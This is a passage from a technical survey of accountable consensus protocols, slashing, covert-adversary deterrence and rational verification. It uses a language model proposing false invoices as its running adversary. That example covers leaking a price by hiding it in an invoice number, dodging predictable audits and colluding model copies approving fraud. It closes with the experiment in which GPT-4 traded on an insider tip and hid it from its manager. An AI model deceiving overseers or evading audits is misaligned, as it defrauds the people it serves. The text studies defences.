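The guarantees for PBFT and HotStuff hold only while f is at most 2t. Beyond that, the faulty components can form a quorum by themselves, and it's possible that no correct component ever sees the incriminating messages. LibraBFT, a relative of HotStuff built for the cryptocurrency Diem, preserves the evidence even if all but two components are faulty, because its blocks contain the earlier certificates and a component can't vote on a block it hasn't received. Sheng and colleagues wrote a program for Diem that collects the certificates and identifies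 the faulty components. They tested it by running each faulty server as two copies with the same identity, one on each side of a divided network, much like A and B above.

### Why a smaller group can convict only one

On a synchronous network, protocols with signatures can mask t Byzantine faults with only 2t + 1 components. Sheng and colleagues proved that, after a conflict in any protocol that does this, nobody can be sure of convicting more than one culprit, even with the records of every component.

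With three components and t = 1, the protocol must work when any one component has crashed, so A and B must be able to decide without C, and B and C must be able to decide without A. Now let B and C be faulty. C sends A nothing, while B helps A decide to approve. Separately, B and C produce the records of a run in which A was silent and they decided to reject. An outsider who receives all the records sees that A reports no messages from C and C reports none from A. The records would look the same if A were faulty instead of C, so the outsider can prove only that B is guilty, because B took part in both decisions.

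The argument extends to larger groups by replacing A and C with two sets of t components each. No protocol that masks t faults, with t below n/2, can guarantee identifying more than n − 2t culprits when up to n − t components are faulty. For n = 3t + 1 this limit is t + 1, which PBFT reaches with fewer faults.

### Building the evidence into the protocol

Sheng and colleagues looked for evidence of fault in protocols not designed to produce it. Civit, Gilbert and Gramoli's *Brief Announcement* (2020) presents Polygraph, which they call the first accountable Byzantine consensus algorithm. With fewer than n/3 faulty components, it reaches agreement. If n/3 or more are faulty and two correct components disagree, every correct component can eventually use its own records to prove that at least t + 1 others are guilty.

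Polygraph achieves this by requiring a component that changes its preferred value to attach a "ledger", a set of n − t signed messages that justify the change. The others discard nearly all messages that lack a valid ledger. A component that decides sends everyone a similar set, called a certificate. When two components disagree, one of them can find a ledger that conflicts with the other's certificate from the same round. The ledger and the certificate each contain n − t signatures, so at least t + 1 components signed both. Civit and colleagues warn that accountability requires logs covering a number of rounds at least proportional to n, as well as a search for contradictory messages.

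Civit and colleagues had also argued that PBFT could not become accountable without major changes. Sheng and colleagues disagree, mostly because they use a weaker standard of accountability. Civit and colleagues want the two components that disagree to be able to identify the culprits themselves, whereas Sheng and colleagues let an outsider collect records from witnesses. The weaker standard seems sufficient for a company that investigates an incident afterwards, but it may not be for a network in which nobody is in charge of investigations.

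More recent work makes the choice of protocol less important. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2025), in *Accountable Liveness*, note that designers can add accountability to any partially synchronous protocol without new assumptions about timing. A simple construction shows why this is plausible. After the original protocol produces a decision, each component signs a confirmation of it and sends it to everyone. A component treats the decision as final only when it has n − t matching confirmations. If at most t components are faulty, at least n − t are correct, and they all confirm the same value, so the decision becomes final. If two correct components treat different values as final, at least n − 2t components have signed confirmations of both, and for n = 3t + 1 that is again t + 1. The faulty components may have caused the conflict subtly, many rounds earlier, but they can't make both values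 final without signing confirmations of both in this last round.

All this evidence concerns disagreement. If all four servers approve an invoice that the model made up, the company loses its money, but there are no conflicting quorums from which to identify a culprit.

### Accountability for systems that only expect crashes

Many companies and public bodies run crash-tolerant protocols such as Raft and Paxos because they trust their own machines. These protocols need only n = 2t + 1 components, but a single Byzantine one can break them. *CFT-Forensics* (Tang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the two basic attacks. A dishonest leader can send one entry to half of the group and a different entry to the other half, then add its own vote to both. Alternatively, a dishonest voter can help get an entry accepted and then vote for a new leader that never received it. The new leader, though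 honest, will replace the entry with another.

Tang and colleagues proved that every conflict in this family of protocols results from a version of these attacks, so their method needs to keep much less than PeerReview does. Leaders sign the entries they propose, and every component keeps signed proof of who voted for each leader and who accepted the latest entry. If the same leader signed two conflicting entries, that leader is guilty. Otherwise, at least one component accepted an entry and also voted for a leader it should have rejected, and its signatures for both actions are on record.

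The method guarantees one culprit. It can't guarantee more, because one is all it takes to break such a protocol.

In a test with four machines and short messages, the modified version of Raft reached 87.8 percent of the original's throughput, and each entry took 46 percent (44 milliseconds) longer to confirm. In an experimental system for a central bank's digital currency, spread over a wide area, it kept 97.8 percent of the throughput. An organisation that already runs Raft can therefore get evidence against a compromised machine with much less effort than switching to a Byzantine-tolerant protocol would take, but it isn't protected from the first attack. It also needs an auditor whom everyone trusts and who can collect the machines' records. For simplicity, Tang and colleagues assume there is one.

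### Convicting a component for its silence

The methods so far prove fault from what components signed. A group that wants to stop a service can do so without signing anything. With 100 components, a protocol that tolerates 33 faulty ones needs a quorum of 67, so 34 silent components can prevent every decision.

Nobody can prove a violation of liveness in the strict sense, because a payment that has not gone through today may still go through tomorrow. So Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden require the group to confirm transactions by a deadline. Under ordinary partial synchrony, message delays may be unbounded for any length of time, and network delays could always explain a component's silence. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden therefore also assume that over any sufficiently long period, messages are unreliable for at most a fraction x of the time. They prove that accountable liveness is possible if and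 only if x is below 1/2 and fewer than half of the components are faulty.

In their protocol, whenever a turn passes without progress, each component signs a list of the others it blames. The lists are designed so that correct components never blame each other while the network is working. Because most components are correct, a majority can blame only faulty ones during that time. If the network works more than half the time, a component that a majority blames in more than half of the failed turns must be faulty.

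This rule never convicts an innocent component, but faulty ones can evade it by rotating which of them are silent. If 49 of the 100 components are faulty and 34 are silent at any one time, each needs to be silent in only about 69 percent of turns. If the network also works 51 percent of the time, and the faulty components avoid blame when it doesn't, a majority blames each of them in only about 35 percent of turns.

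Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden solve this by first discarding suspicious turns. While the network works, a majority blames at least n/3 components in every failed turn, all of them faulty. There are fewer than n/2 faulty components in total, so any two such turns have at least

n/3 + n/3 − n/2 = n/6

blamed components in common. The protocol keeps only turns in which a majority blames at least n/3 components, and which share at least n/6 of them with half or more of all the turns. All the turns with a working network pass this test. A turn with a broken network passes only if it shares n/6 blamed components with a turn in which the network worked, so at least that many of the components blamed in it are faulty. On average, then, a majority blames more than n/4 faulty components per remaining turn. Since fewer than n/2 are faulty, at least one must get this blame in more than half of the remaining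 turns, and no correct component can. (The argument assumes that every turn has an honest leader. The real protocol groups several turns together to make this likely.)

A refined version can prove that more of the faulty components were at fault. If up to 40 of 100 components may be faulty and the network fails a third of the time, the formula gives about 27 components that can be proved to be at fault.

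Convictions based on blame lists are less solid than those based on contradictory signatures. Two conflicting votes prove guilt to anyone who trusts the signature scheme, no matter how many components are faulty. A blame list is only testimony, so an outsider who accepts it must also believe that most components are correct and that the network worked most of the time. If either belief is wrong, the protocol may convict an innocent component.

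### What happens after a conviction

Once the culprits are known, the others can remove them and carry on. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden mention manual intervention and also describe an automated method. A wrapper runs an accountable protocol until it detects a conflict, then starts a recovery procedure that uses the evidence to identify the culprits and restarts the protocol without them. During recovery, messages must arrive within a known time bound, which can be much longer than the delays the protocol expects in normal operation. The same procedure works with convictions for silence.

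Removing faulty members can restore a group that had more of them than it could tolerate. Suppose seven servers tolerate two faults, but four are faulty and cause a conflict. The evidence proves that at least three of them are faulty. Removing those three leaves four servers, which can tolerate one fault and have at most one. The outcome is worse in the original four-server example, where removing A and B leaves only C and D, which are correct but can't tolerate any further fault.

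C still has the invoice recorded as approved and D has it as rejected, and the evidence against A and B doesn't settle which record should stand. If the company has already paid because of C's record and D's turns out to be the one that stands, somebody has to get the money back. In a blockchain, the culprits' confiscated deposits can help cover such losses. A language model has no deposit to confiscate, so the loss falls on the company or on whoever agreed to be liable for the model. The next section discusses whether the prospect of losing a deposit prevents the attack.

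## When does the risk of being caught make cheating unprofitable?

A deposit deters an attack only if the attacker expects to lose more than it gains. The deposit must therefore be larger when the attacker is less likely to be caught, and no deposit is large enough if the attacker can stop others from taking it.

### The break-even point

Suppose the firm that supplies the company's language model has secretly set it up to propose false invoices, and keeps the money. A successful attempt earns the firm G. The auditor catches each attempt with probability ε, the deterrence factor. If the auditor catches an attempt, the firm pays L out of a deposit it left with the company. A later part of the report discusses the harder question of what could count as a penalty for the model itself.

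If the code holds every payment selected for audit until the auditor has phoned the supplier, a caught cheater gains nothing. The expected profit from an attempt is then (1 − ε)G − εL, which is zero or less if

ε ≥ G/(G + L).

If the code pays first and the firm keeps the money even when caught, the firm earns G every time. The expected profit is G − εL, so the condition becomes

ε ≥ G/L.

When L is smaller than G, no audit rate meets this second condition, because cheating pays even if the auditor catches every attempt.

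Suppose a false invoice is for 40 euros and the penalty is 100. If the code holds payments, the auditor must catch at least 40/140 of the attempts, or about 29 percent, to make cheating unprofitable. If the code pays first, the auditor must catch at least 40 percent. The company audits only 20 percent of payments, so the firm profits from cheating either way. To deter cheating without more audits, the company would have to raise the penalty to 160 euros if it holds payments and to 200 if it doesn't.

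An honest party often has more to lose than its deposit, because a caught cheater also forfeits what honesty would have earned. Schwartzbach (2021), in *Payment Schemes from Limited Information with Applications in Distributed Computing*, includes this in a model of covert protocols. An honest run is worth 1 to each party, a successful cheat is worth u, and a caught cheater gets 0. Without deposits, cheating pays if (1 − ε)u > 1. If a successful cheat is worth three times as much as an honest run, ε must therefore be at least 2/3. A deposit D makes a smaller ε sufficient. For honesty to beat cheating by a margin of δ, the deposit must satisfy

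D ≥ ((1 − ε)u − 1 + δ)/ε.

With ε = 1/5 and u = 3, the deposit comes to 7 + 5δ, so each extra unit of the margin δ adds five units to it. Schwartzbach proves that deposits must grow at least in proportion to the margin in any scheme that pays out no more than it collects.

These calculations assume that the cheater is risk-neutral, so it treats a 20 percent chance of losing 200 euros like a certain loss of 40. They also assume that, in Schwartzbach's words, "everything has a price". A cheater that wants one particular outcome and doesn't care about money has no finite G.

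The observer must also be able to tell cheating from honesty. Schwartzbach leaves false inputs out of the model because they produce the same observations as true ones. If a supplier takes part in the fraud and confirms a false invoice by phone, the auditor hears what an honest supplier would say. A larger deposit doesn't help, because the company has no grounds to take it.

### Twenty attempts

Even a weak audit will probably catch a cheater who keeps trying. With ε = 0.1, the probability of catching at least one of twenty independent attempts is

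1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88.

A cheater who continues until caught succeeds (1 − ε)/ε times on average, which is nine when ε = 0.1. With invoices of 40 euros, the company loses 360 euros on average before it catches the cheater. If the cheater then pays L once and has to stop, the total expected profit is G(1 − ε)/ε − L. This is zero at the same ε as for a single attempt, so repeating the attempt can't make unprofitable cheating profitable.

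A cheater is more likely to escape detection at least once if the attempts are simultaneous. Suppose ε = 0.9 and the cheater makes twenty attempts before the auditor reports on any of them. Each escapes detection with probability 0.1, so the probability that at least one does is again 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 0.88. If the attempts came one after another and the company stopped everything at the first detection, the probability would be only 0.1, because the first attempt would have to escape.

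A penalty that the cheater can pay only once also deters less when the cheater makes several attempts at the same time. At ε = 0.9, a deposit of G/9 is enough to deter a single attempt. Twenty simultaneous attempts earn 2G on average if the code holds payments for audit, and the cheater almost certainly loses the deposit. Deterring them therefore takes a deposit of about 2G, 18 times as large. The company can avoid this by charging a penalty for each false invoice or by limiting how many payments may await an audit.

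All of this assumes the attempts are independent. If the auditor always overlooks one kind of forgery, twenty copies of it are no more likely to expose the cheater than one.

Whether ε = 0.1 or even ε = 0.9 is good enough depends on the harm. The company can recover from the loss of 360 euros, and the daily cap limits how fast it loses money. It needs to find the fraud at some point, and repetition makes that more likely.

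Other harm is complete after one success. Suppose the mail mentions the lowest price the company would accept in a pending sale, and the model hides this figure in the invoice number of a one-euro payment to the buyer. Once the buyer knows the price, the company cannot undo the disclosure. To keep the probability of any undetected success in twenty attempts to at most 1 percent, the company would need ε ≥ 0.99^(1/20), or about 99.95 percent. The audit must also come before the payment, because decoding the number afterwards would not prevent the leak.

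### Who takes the deposit?

The expected penalty is εL only if every caught cheater pays L. If the company collects the penalty in only a fraction r of the cases it detects, the expected penalty falls to rεL. When r is zero, the penalty deters no one, however large ε and L are.

The penalty Aumann and Lindell had in mind, a damaged reputation, means little on the internet, where a cheater can return under a new name. In *Financially Backed Covert Security*, Faust, Hazay and colleagues therefore have every party pay a deposit to a judge before the protocol starts. If the judge receives valid evidence of cheating, it destroys the cheater's deposit; otherwise it returns everyone's money. The judge can be a smart contract, a program that the participants of a blockchain run jointly. Running the contract incurs fees, so Faust and colleagues design the evidence so that the judge has to recompute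 only one message instead of the whole protocol. Their guarantees assume that the judge is trustworthy.

That assumption is reasonable as long as the cheaters don't run the blockchain. In a proof-of-stake blockchain, validators deposit coins, known as their stake, and vote on each new block of transactions. Slashing confiscates a validator's stake, typically because the validator signed votes for two conflicting blocks. Validators have a reason to cast such votes, because they can spend the same coins twice if there are two versions of the record.

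Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2024), in *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus*, studied when an attack of this kind can be made costly for the attackers alone. Bitcoin has no stake to confiscate, and the usual arguments for its security rely on everyone suffering. Either the price of the currency collapses after an attack, or the community changes the software so that the attackers' specialised hardware becomes worthless, along with everybody else's. Budish and colleagues want a protocol in which honest participants can always recover what they invested, while attackers who cause conflicting decisions lose part of theirs. They obtained three results:

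- If honest participants may go offline at any time, no protocol can do this against attackers with half of the resources. The attackers can run the protocol among themselves, as if everyone else were offline, and publish the resulting record later. A newcomer then sees two records and can't tell which half was honest.
- If message delays have no known bound, no protocol can do it against attackers with a third of the resources. The attackers can vote both ways with two groups that can't reach each other, then sell their stake and leave before the groups compare notes.
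- If honest participants stay online and can always reach one another within a known time, a protocol exists that works against any attackers with less than two thirds of the stake.

The known time in the last result can be days or weeks, and participants may communicate by phone during it. The protocol makes validators wait longer than that before they can withdraw their stake, so the evidence arrives while the stake can still be confiscated. The honest participants then agree on a new starting state in which the culprits have lost at least a third of all the stake. Attackers who held 60 percent of the stake therefore lose at least 5/9 of it. Budish and colleagues prove that no protocol can guarantee a larger loss, because attackers need to use only a third of all the stake dishonestly.

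### Register first, sign later

Chung and Liu-Zhang (2026), in *Too Late to Slash*, question an earlier step in the case for slashing, which is the claim that rational validators won't look for accomplices. Without slashing, a validator could sign two conflicting blocks and wait to see who joined in, at no cost if nobody did. With slashing, those signatures forfeit its stake before it knows whether anyone else is willing. Chung and Liu-Zhang describe a way to find out for free:

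1. Someone publishes a smart contract in which validators can register their willingness to attack. To register, a validator signs a statement of intent. It has not signed any conflicting blocks, so there is no evidence against it.
2. After a deadline, the contract adds up the voting weight of everyone who registered and compares it with the "monopoly threshold". This is the smallest weight that lets a coalition finalise two conflicting blocks and also decide which transactions enter the record.
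3. If the total is below the threshold, the contract cancels the attack. Nobody has broken a rule or lost anything.
4. If the total reaches the threshold, the registered validators sign the conflicting blocks. From then on they keep out every transaction that would slash one of them, and let in their own requests to withdraw their stakes.

The attack works because slashing is a transaction. It takes effect only when validators include it in a finalised block, and by the time there is evidence, the coalition decides what goes into the blocks.

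Suppose 100 validators have each staked 30,000 euros, the threshold is 67 validators, and the attack would earn each participant one euro. By the first inequality above, a one in 30,001 chance of losing the stake would be enough to deter them. But if only 60 register, the attack doesn't take place, and if 70 register, each earns a euro and keeps its stake, so the chance of losing it is zero in both cases. Chung and Liu-Zhang prove that following this plan is a Nash equilibrium for any positive gain, even though validators don't know in advance who else is willing.

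Two countermeasures fail in their model. If the blockchain rewards validators for reporting one another, the contract requires an extra deposit from everyone who registers, at least as large as all the rewards they could earn by reporting others, and keeps it if any participant is slashed. If the blockchain punishes registration itself, validators would register through anonymous accounts, and no rule could punish them without sometimes punishing honest validators too.

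The theorem doesn't show that validators will attack. If nobody else registers, a validator does just as well by staying honest, so universal honesty is also an equilibrium. Chung and Liu-Zhang call their construction idealised. It ignores transaction fees and any fall the attack might cause in the price of the coins the attackers withdraw. The attack also requires a larger coalition than is needed just to cause conflicting decisions. In a protocol with quorums of two thirds, validators need about two thirds of the votes to finalise blocks without help. Budish and colleagues' guarantee ends at the same threshold. Chung and Liu-Zhang add that slashing remains useful against carelessness, such as running the same validator key on two machines.

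Members of smaller coalitions may still betray one another. *STAKE* (Naderi and Gramoli, 2026) proposes a protocol that extends the bait from *TRAP* to a long series of decisions and pays for it with the other attackers' stakes. Validators encrypt the evidence they submit, so the attackers can't tell who has betrayed them until it is too late to respond. Naderi and Gramoli claim that the protocol needs only slightly more than a third of the validators to be honest, even without a known bound on message delays, if stakes are large enough relative to the coins that attackers could spend twice. This is compatible with the impossibility result for a third of the resources, which assumes that all the attackers are committed. Naderi and Gramoli assume that fewer than a third are, and that the rest will change sides for money.

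Chung and Liu-Zhang see a remedy only outside the protocol once a coalition has reached the monopoly threshold. A bank can rely on collateral because the bank, not the borrower, seizes it. The equivalent for a blockchain is "social slashing", in which a court intervenes or the community restarts the record without the attackers' stakes. This is slower and depends on human judgement, but the attackers don't control it.

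The company in the payment example is in the same position as the bank. It holds the supplier firm's deposit, and the language model has no part in deciding whether the company takes it. That would change if the company, to save money, had more copies of the model do the audits and decide on penalties. If those copies shared the first one's aims, they could approve every false invoice, and the supplier firm would keep its deposit, however large.

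## Do weaker adversary models make verification easier?

A weaker adversary model changes what somebody has to prove, and the new statement can be harder to check than the old one. As before, let B be the set of everything the language model could do, and let φ be the property that every payment settles a genuine invoice. Under demonic choice, the company would have to prove φ for all of B. It can't, because the model can invent an invoice. The weaker assumptions lead to these tasks instead:

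| Assumption | Behaviours the proof must cover | What it must show for each |
|---|---|---|
| Demonic choice | all of B | φ |
| Crash and omission faults | those that follow the protocol except for lost messages | φ |
| Rational component | those that are best for the language model under its utility function | φ |
| Covert adversary | all of B | on average, the auditor catches at least a share ε of the false payments |
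| Accountability | all of B | every false payment leaves signed evidence of who proposed it, and no evidence implicates a correct component |

### When a proof carries over

A proof that covers all of B also covers every part of B. The company can therefore prove the daily cap once, under demonic choice, and the cap also holds if the model crashes, loses messages or acts out of self-interest. The same is true of the share of false payments caught and of the signed evidence.

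A proof may no longer apply if the assumption about another component changes. Suppose the auditor is a freelancer who gets a fixed fee per case and can skip the phone call by approving the invoice unread. The proof of a 20 percent detection rate assumed that he always calls. If he is rational and nobody checks his work, he never calls, and the rate drops to zero even though the language model has not changed.

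A rational component has more possible behaviours to check than an honest one, but fewer than a Byzantine one. A proof that a protocol tolerates t Byzantine components out of n covers every combination of behaviours in which at least n − t components follow the protocol exactly. If those n − t are rational instead of honest, they may all depart from it slightly, as in Clement and colleagues' counterexample to the Dolev–Strong protocol, and the proof doesn't cover that case.

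### Checking only what rational agents would do

The standard automated method of verification is model checking, in which a program explores a finite description of a system to check whether a property holds. The property is usually a formula in temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "eventually". Wooldridge, Gutierrez and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Verification*, argue that when the components act for owners with different aims, this method leaves out an important influence on how the system behaves, namely those aims. On eBay, for example, auctions end at a fixed time, and many bidders wait until the last moment to bid. This habit follows from what the bidders want, so a description of the bids that eBay permits doesn't predict it.

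Rational verification therefore adds each agent's preferences to the description. In the simplest version, each agent has a goal, which is also a temporal formula. The agent prefers every run of the system that achieves the goal to every run that doesn't, and is otherwise indifferent. Wooldridge and colleagues define four problems:

- **Is-NE:** Is a given combination of strategies a Nash equilibrium?
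- **Non-Emptiness:** Does the system have any Nash equilibrium?
- **E-Nash:** Does φ hold in at least one equilibrium?
- **A-Nash:** Does φ hold in every equilibrium?

A safety proof needs A-Nash. Abate, Gutierrez and colleagues (2021), in *Rational verification*, write it as

for all σ ∈ NE(M): ρ(σ) ⊨ φ,

where NE(M) is the set of equilibria of the system M, and ρ(σ) is the run that the strategies σ produce.

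Wooldridge and colleagues illustrate these problems with two agents, here called Anna and Ben, who exchange files. At each step, each agent either uploads or downloads, and a download succeeds only if the other agent is uploading. Both want to download successfully infinitely many times.

If both always download, neither ever succeeds. This is still an equilibrium, because Anna gains nothing by uploading if Ben never does. Taking turns is also an equilibrium, and both achieve their goals. If both upload in the first step, both download in the second, and so on, neither succeeds. This is not an equilibrium, because Anna could do better by downloading whenever Ben uploads.

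Wooldridge and colleagues write that in every equilibrium of this game, either both agents achieve their goals or neither does. But their own definition also allows an equilibrium in which only one does. If Anna always downloads and Ben always uploads, she achieves her goal, and he can't achieve his by changing his own strategy. Let φ be the property that both succeed forever. The answer to E-Nash is then yes, because they might take turns, but the answer to A-Nash is no.

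The choice of problem also matters for the company's deposit. In the earlier break-even case, the code holds payments for audit, and a penalty of 160 euros reduces the supplier firm's expected profit from a false invoice to zero. Honesty is then one of the firm's best strategies, so the answer to Is-NE is yes. But cheating is equally good, so the answer to A-Nash for genuineness is no. The BAR model resolves this tie by assuming that rational components follow the protocol when they gain nothing by departing from it. Raising the penalty to 161 euros makes the expected profit from cheating negative, so the assumption is no longer needed.

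The answer to A-Nash can also be yes merely because the game has no equilibrium. Suppose the model can commit one fraud, which earns 40 · (1 − 1/d) euros if it waits until day d. Waiting one more day always earns more, so there is no best strategy and no equilibrium. φ then holds vacuously in every equilibrium, even though any sensible cheater would eventually cheat. Brice (2026) discusses this problem as "the temptation of chaos" in *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* and proposes that, in games where no fully rational response may exist, the property should hold against every response that is as rational as possible.

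### What preferences add to the cost

Computer scientists classify such problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the input size n. PSPACE problems can be solved with memory that grows polynomially in n. 2EXPTIME problems can take time that grows like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, which already has 309 digits when n = 10. A problem is complete for a class if it is among the hardest problems in that class.

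The table combines results from Wooldridge and colleagues with results from *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2022). LTL and CTL are two common temporal logics. GR(1) is a part of LTL for statements such as "if requests keep arriving, answers keep following".

| Problem | Agents' goals | Property to check | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model checking | none | CTL | polynomial time |
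| Model checking | none | LTL | PSPACE-complete |
| Is-NE | LTL | none | PSPACE-complete |
| Non-Emptiness | LTL | none | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| E-Nash and A-Nash | LTL | LTL | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| E-Nash | GR(1) | LTL | PSPACE-complete |
| E-Nash | highest long-run average payoff | LTL | PSPACE-complete |
| E-Nash | highest long-run average payoff | GR(1) | NP-complete |

If both the goals and the property are in GR(1), E-Nash takes only polynomial time for a fixed number of agents.

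Searching for equilibria is hard because of the agents who don't achieve their goals. An outcome in which an agent fails is stable only if the other agents can still keep it from its goal whenever it departs from its strategy. Checking this requires deciding whether the others have a winning strategy against that agent, and for LTL goals that problem is itself 2EXPTIME-complete.

*Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (2020) reports that its algorithm takes doubly exponential time in the size of the agents' goals but only singly exponential time in the size of the system's description. Verification may therefore be manageable when the goals are short. In the paper's experiments, most of the time went into translating the goals and the system description into a standard form of game. However, Gutierrez and colleagues note that the problem is undecidable if agents can't observe everything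 that happens, which means no algorithm solves it in all cases.

The company can avoid most of this difficulty because its code and its auditor are not players. If the incoming mail is also fixed and there is no random audit, the language model is the only agent, and two ordinary model checks are enough. The first determines whether any run achieves the language model's goal. If one does, the second has to show that every run that achieves the goal also satisfies φ. If no run does, all runs are equally good for the language model, so the second check has to show that all of them satisfy φ. With a goal such as "supplier X eventually gets paid", φ will usually fail, because the language model can achieve this goal and also propose a false invoice.

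### Selfish and Byzantine components together

Proving that a BAR protocol has a property takes two steps. The first is to show that the property holds when the rational components follow the protocol and the Byzantine ones do anything. The second is to show that the rational components will follow it. In *Model Checking Coalition Nash Equilibria in MAD Distributed Systems*, Mari, Melatti and colleagues (2009) point out that ordinary model checkers can handle the first step if the description lets Byzantine components take any available action. (MAD stands for "multiple administrative domains", meaning no central administrator owns all the machines.) In 2008, the group published an algorithm for the second step that considered only agents who act alone. The 2009 version also allows coalitions.

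For every agent and every state, the user specifies which actions are possible, which ones the protocol prescribes, and what reward each coalition gets. The program then works backwards from the last round. For a coalition C and a given set of Byzantine agents, it computes two values for each state s with h + 1 rounds left:

v(s, h + 1) = max over C's possible actions, min over the others' actions, of r + β · v(s′, h)

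u(s, h + 1) = min over C's prescribed actions, min over the others' actions, of r + β · u(s′, h)

Here r is the coalition's reward in this round, s′ is the next state, and β is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The Byzantine agents may do anything, while everyone else outside the coalition follows the protocol. So v is the most that the coalition can guarantee itself, and u is the least it gets by following the protocol. The protocol passes if v exceeds u by no more than a small tolerance in every initial state, for every coalition and every set of Byzantine agents up to the chosen sizes. Because of β, distant rounds hardly matter, and in the tests the program never had to compute more than 27 rounds ahead.

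One test used a simplified streaming service in which each agent can save effort by not passing on data, but everyone loses the service if too few take part. With nine agents, the protocol passed with coalitions of up to two agents alongside up to three Byzantine agents. It failed with four Byzantine agents, and with coalitions of three even when no agent was Byzantine.

Checking eleven agents took ten minutes with coalitions of up to two and up to three Byzantine agents. Checking sixteen agents, with up to five Byzantine ones, took almost 30 hours and about 4.5 gigabytes of memory. With 18, the program exceeded its limit of three days or eight gigabytes. In a more complicated scenario with shared jobs, checking six agents took up to three hours with coalitions of two. These games are still large, and a table of every combination of strategies for one of them would have more than 5 × 10²¹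 entries. Mari and colleagues also tried representing all coalitions at once instead of checking them one by one, but this was slower in every test that both versions completed.

Brice gives another way to model hostile and self-interested agents in one game. In a strong secure equilibrium, no coalition can harm an outsider without also harming one of its own members. A fully untrusted agent can be modeled as a player who always wins. Nothing can harm such a player, so the equilibrium has to withstand any attack it might join. A fully trusted agent can be modeled as a player who loses whenever anyone else does, so it never joins an attack.

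All these methods depend on a complete list of the agents' options. *Towards a Game-Theoretic Security Analysis of Off-Chain Protocols* (2021) criticises an earlier analysis of payment channels, in which two people pay each other privately and report the final balance to a blockchain. Because that analysis considered only honest reports, it couldn't determine whether the protocol deterred the obvious fraud of reporting an outdated balance.

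### Computing the chance of detection

The covert model needs a different calculation because the company wants a bound on a probability rather than a yes-or-no answer. As in Aumann and Lindell's definition, the bound has to scale with how much the model cheats. The company can therefore use a program that adds 1 for every false payment the auditor catches and subtracts ε for every false payment the model proposes. The bound holds if the smallest expected total across all strategies is at least zero. Because these strategies include those that cheat at only one moment, the bound then holds at every moment.

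Suppose a programmer wants to spread the audits evenly and has the code pick exactly one payment at random from each block of five. The code holds the selected payment until the auditor has phoned, and the model can see the hold. If the second payment in a block is on hold, the model knows that the remaining three will go through unchecked. It can wait for the audit in each block and cheat afterwards, and the auditor will never catch it. A test with false invoices at random positions would still show a detection rate of 20 percent, but the guaranteed ε, calculated over all strategies, is zero. With an independent draw for each payment, the guaranteed ε is 1/5.

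A system in which one agent makes choices and chance determines everything else is a Markov decision process. For a fixed number of payments, a program can calculate the smallest total by working backwards from the last payment, in time polynomial in the number of states. This makes the audit much easier to verify than a game among several selfish parties. The method covers only part of a cryptographic protocol such as Aumann and Lindell's. It can calculate the risk of garbling one circuit wrongly, but cryptographers must separately prove that nobody can read the encrypted tables.

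A stochastic game is one in which several agents make choices and chance also plays a part. *Equilibria-based Probabilistic Model Checking for Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2018) presents a logic and a tool for checking equilibria in such games. Santos's doctoral thesis on the same kind of game uses social welfare equilibria, the ones with the highest total payoff. Considering only these is a reasonable way to predict what cooperative agents will do, but it's too optimistic for a safety proof. In the file-sharing game, it would leave out the equilibrium in which both agents only download.

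Rajasekaran and Vardi (2025), in *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems*, studied how hard it is to check whether given strategies form an equilibrium in stochastic games with a fixed number of steps. The problem is EXPTIME-complete for Nash equilibria, so the time needed can grow exponentially. For subgame-perfect equilibria, it is in PSPACE and so probably easier. This surprised them because subgame perfection is the stricter requirement. The strategies must remain an equilibrium after every possible history, which rules out threats that nobody would carry out. They explain that the check for subgame perfection can run in parallel, while the Nash check has steps that must be done in order.

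### Less work, or a theorem that is true

Only crash and omission faults clearly reduce the work of verification. Suppose the model can make up to ten proposals a day, each for a whole number of euros from 1 to 100. If it can choose any amount or propose nothing each time, there are 101¹⁰ possible days, or about 10²⁰. If the protocol fixes every proposal and the model can only lose some of them, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible days. Replicated systems also become smaller. Under partial synchrony, tolerating one such fault takes three servers instead of four. If each server has ten states, a program then has to examine 1,000 combinations instead of 10,000.

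Even so, the worst-case proof can be shorter when the property holds. The proof of the daily cap takes a few lines and requires no description of the language model. A proof that assumes omission faults would first have to specify what the model does when it follows the protocol.

The covert model and accountability don't reduce the number of behaviours to check, and they require the description to include probabilities or signed logs. But they let us verify statements that are true of any language model, whereas φ itself is false. Verification under the rational model can establish φ, but somebody has to supply the utility function, and with several rational parties the check can take far more computation than an ordinary one.

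A designer who doesn't know the exact payoffs can leave them as symbols. *Scaling CheckMate for Game-Theoretic Security* (2024) describes a tool that does this for blockchain protocols. If a protocol is insecure, the tool produces an example attack and the weakest conditions on the payoffs that would prevent it. For the audit with held payments, the condition would be ε > G/(G + L), where G is the gain from a successful fraud and L is the penalty. No such tool can determine G and L for a language model.

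## Do language models act as if they weigh the chance of being caught?

Experiments can at least show whether a language model's behaviour changes when detection becomes more likely. Suppose the company announces that from tomorrow it will audit every payment instead of one in five. What this does to the number of false invoices depends on where they come from:

- If they are errors, the number stays about the same. The model misreads a delivery note as often on an audited day as on any other, and its mistakes have no common direction.
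- If the model has a covert disposition, meaning that it behaves like Aumann and Lindell's covert adversary, the number falls. It rises again when audits seem unlikely.
- If the model is a worst-case opponent that does harm whenever it can, the number also stays the same, but it is as high as the code allows.

An opponent could wait for the best moment and look honest or careless until then. No number of experiments can rule that out, so experiments can only test for an opponent that takes every opportunity. An announcement about audits is also part of the prompt, and a model may respond to it for reasons unrelated to detection.

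### The insider-trading experiment

In 2023, Scheurer and colleagues had GPT-4 play an investment manager at a fictional firm. It received a tip about an unannounced merger and later had to report to its own manager. GPT-4 sometimes traded on the tip and hid this from its manager, although nobody had told it to lie. The researchers also varied the stated risk of discovery, as newer studies have done with later models.

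Shkolnikov (2026) argues in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* that the experiment doesn't show that GPT-4 had a deceptive aim of its own. The prompt supplied the role, the goal and the pressure to perform, so GPT-4 may have been continuing a story about a crooked trader. Chance also affects the output, because a language model calculates a probability for each possible next word and the software then picks one at random according to those probabilities. In a separate test with a factual log, about one answer in five was false under settings that made a false answer possible, including some where the model had given the true answer a higher probability.

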